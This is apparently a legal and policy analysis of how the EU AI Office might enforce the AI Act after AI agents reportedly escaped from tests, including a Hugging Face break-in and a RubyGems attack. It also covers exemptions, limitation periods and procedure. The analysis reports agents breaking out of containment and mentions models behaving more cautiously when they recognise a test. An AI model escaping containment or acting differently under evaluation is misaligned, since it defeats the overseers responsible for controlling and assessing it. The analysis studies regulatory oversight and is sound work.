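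Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as having been put into service.

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews the opposite. The official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The incident affected some of Hugging Face's EU customers. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

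The comparison helps explain why the EU should care, but it is a weak legal argument. A company places a model on the market by supplying it commercially, and an agent breaking into a server does not supply the model to anyone. If an accidental effect in Europe were enough, one stray connection could bring a lab under the model rules even if it had never sold anything there.

The exemption in Article 2 does not cover "testing in real world conditions". This exception probably does not help the Commission with an escape, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system outside the laboratory, and an escape is unplanned.

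The people who spoke to Bloomberg described a more promising argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. Some of the Act's duties therefore clearly apply before release, so Scannell's reading looks too absolute.

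The exemption and Article 55 still have to fit together, and there are two obvious ways to do it:

- **Narrow reading:** The duties begin when a model reaches the EU market. From then on, its provider must take account of what happened during development, including any escape.
- **Broad reading:** The duties apply throughout development, so the AI Office can act over a model that no customer has ever used.

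The narrow reading is easier to defend because it leaves the exemption some purpose. Under that reading, if a model escapes during testing and the developer later releases it in Europe, the AI Office can still ask whether the developer's risk assessment dealt with the escape honestly and whether its safeguards changed. Such a case could succeed even if the Court of Justice agreed with Scannell about testing.

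The narrow reading leaves a gap, however. A developer could keep its most capable model for internal use, and that model's escape may do as much harm as a released model's. The Commission's guidelines count some internal models as placed on the market, such as those essential to a service the company sells, but the rules would not cover a model used only for research.

The companies' position is complicated by the Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. Its safety chapter commits signatories to managing risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The companies could still argue in court that they had promised more than the law requires, but that would embarrass companies that advertise their commitment to safety.

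### The procedural rules are already in force for models

Two sets of rules govern how the AI Office runs a case. One of them, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), covers models. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

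The draft that the Commission published on 12 October covers AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision, such as a developer's own chatbot. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes rules much like those for models. Consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the text by the end of the year but does not appear to have done so yet. The delay does not affect a case about OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

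The Commission has five years to fine a developer, counted from the day the breach happened or, if it continued, the day it stopped. The five years restart with each investigative step, including a request for information, a request for access to a model, an invitation to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. The maximum is normally ten years in total, but time during which the EU courts are considering a Commission decision does not count.

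If a breach ended in July 2026, the Commission's deadline would initially be July 2031. A request for information in October 2026 would move it to October 2031. Later steps could extend it further, but not beyond July 2036.

These limits will put little pressure on a slow regulator. Four of the 13 Irish fines on platforms came more than five years after the inquiry opened, and even those would have met the AI Act's limits as long as the regulator took a formal step every few years.

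**Access to the file.** A developer can see the evidence only after the Commission sends it preliminary findings. It then receives the documents cited in them, with business secrets removed. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the full file, and they may not show it to the developer's employees. The Commission has good reason for this limit because a file may contain rivals' secrets or security details. But the people who understand a model best usually work for its developer, and they may never see a document that could help the developer's defence.

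The developer gets at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission can ignore late submissions but should do so carefully, because the Irish regulator lost part of its TikTok case after refusing to consider one more expert opinion.

The Commission can demand the same access a developer's employees have, including to the weights, source code and servers. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. This makes it much harder for a developer to recognise a test and respond with a more cautious version of the model.

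The AI Act itself contains no emergency power over models, but Article 5 of the July regulation gives the Commission one. Before opening proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law. It can even keep a model off the market. This could give the AI Office the kind of fast tool that worked well for data protection regulators.

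The Commission's power to block a product may not survive a legal challenge. The Act required the Commission to write detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for cases that could end in fines, and a developer would argue that this power is neither. The regulation also sets no penalty for ignoring such an order. The Commission has not announced any use of the power, and a first attempt would probably be challenged in the EU courts within weeks.

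### How the first months compare with the GDPR's

The AI Office sent its first formal requests 22 days after its powers began, but Ireland had moved even faster under the GDPR. Four months after the GDPR took effect, the Irish Commission already had formal inquiries open into Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and LinkedIn, as well as the Hive case. None of those produced a decision in less than four and a half years. We can therefore infer very little from a fast start about how a case will end.

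The Irish Hive inquiry then stalled for more than two years after Facebook gave its main explanation. The AI Office now has the companies' answers, so it has reached a similar point and risks a similar delay. If it opens proceedings in December or January, this step will have taken two or three months. It would also be keeping pace with enforcement of the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened its case against X about four months after the rules for the largest platforms began to apply.

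The AI Office relies more on voluntary disclosure than regulators did under the GDPR. The early Irish cases often began with complaints from users, who could tell that an app demanded too much data but have no way of noticing that a model has escaped from a test. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, 高 reports. OpenAI also notified the EU of the break-in under the Act, according to Euractiv, so the dispute may be about timing.

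The RubyGems attack shows the weakness better. It happened in May, and the public learned of it in September from outside researchers. OpenAI may have told the AI Office privately before then, but nothing suggests that it did. The scientific panel has warned that many incidents may go unreported. The October requests addressed this by asking companies to disclose all containment breaches, so a company that leaves one out now risks a fine for an incomplete answer.

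The AI Office has a few other sources of information. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. But ENISA's access also began voluntarily, when Anthropic offered the agency a Mythos model before the AI Office could demand one, according to Agence Europe.

The GDPR record suggests that late reporting could make a good first case. Ireland first fined a large platform when it penalized Twitter for notifying a data breach late and documenting it poorly. The AI Act has a similar reporting duty, and the Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

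OpenAI's management reportedly knew about the Graz wiki weeks before confirming it publicly, and the Commission would not say when the company's report arrived. To fine OpenAI for that delay, the AI Office would have to show that posting messages on a wiki was a serious incident, which is doubtful. The Hugging Face break-in would be a much stronger example if that report was late too.

**Arguments over scope** have come earlier in the AI Office's first cases than the most damaging ones did under the GDPR. Meta waited seven years to challenge the breadth of the Hive inquiry in court, and OpenAI's Italian fine was overturned on jurisdictional grounds three years after the ban on ChatGPT. The AI Office knows from the start where its case is weakest and can choose its charges accordingly.

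No binding answer is available in advance, though, because the Court of Justice will rule on the research exemption only once someone brings the question before it. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far answered the AI Office's questions instead of contesting its right to ask them, and they have little reason to sue over a questionnaire. A formal decision that found a breach during testing would give them a reason, and the Commission would then have to defend its reading of the Act with a fine at stake.
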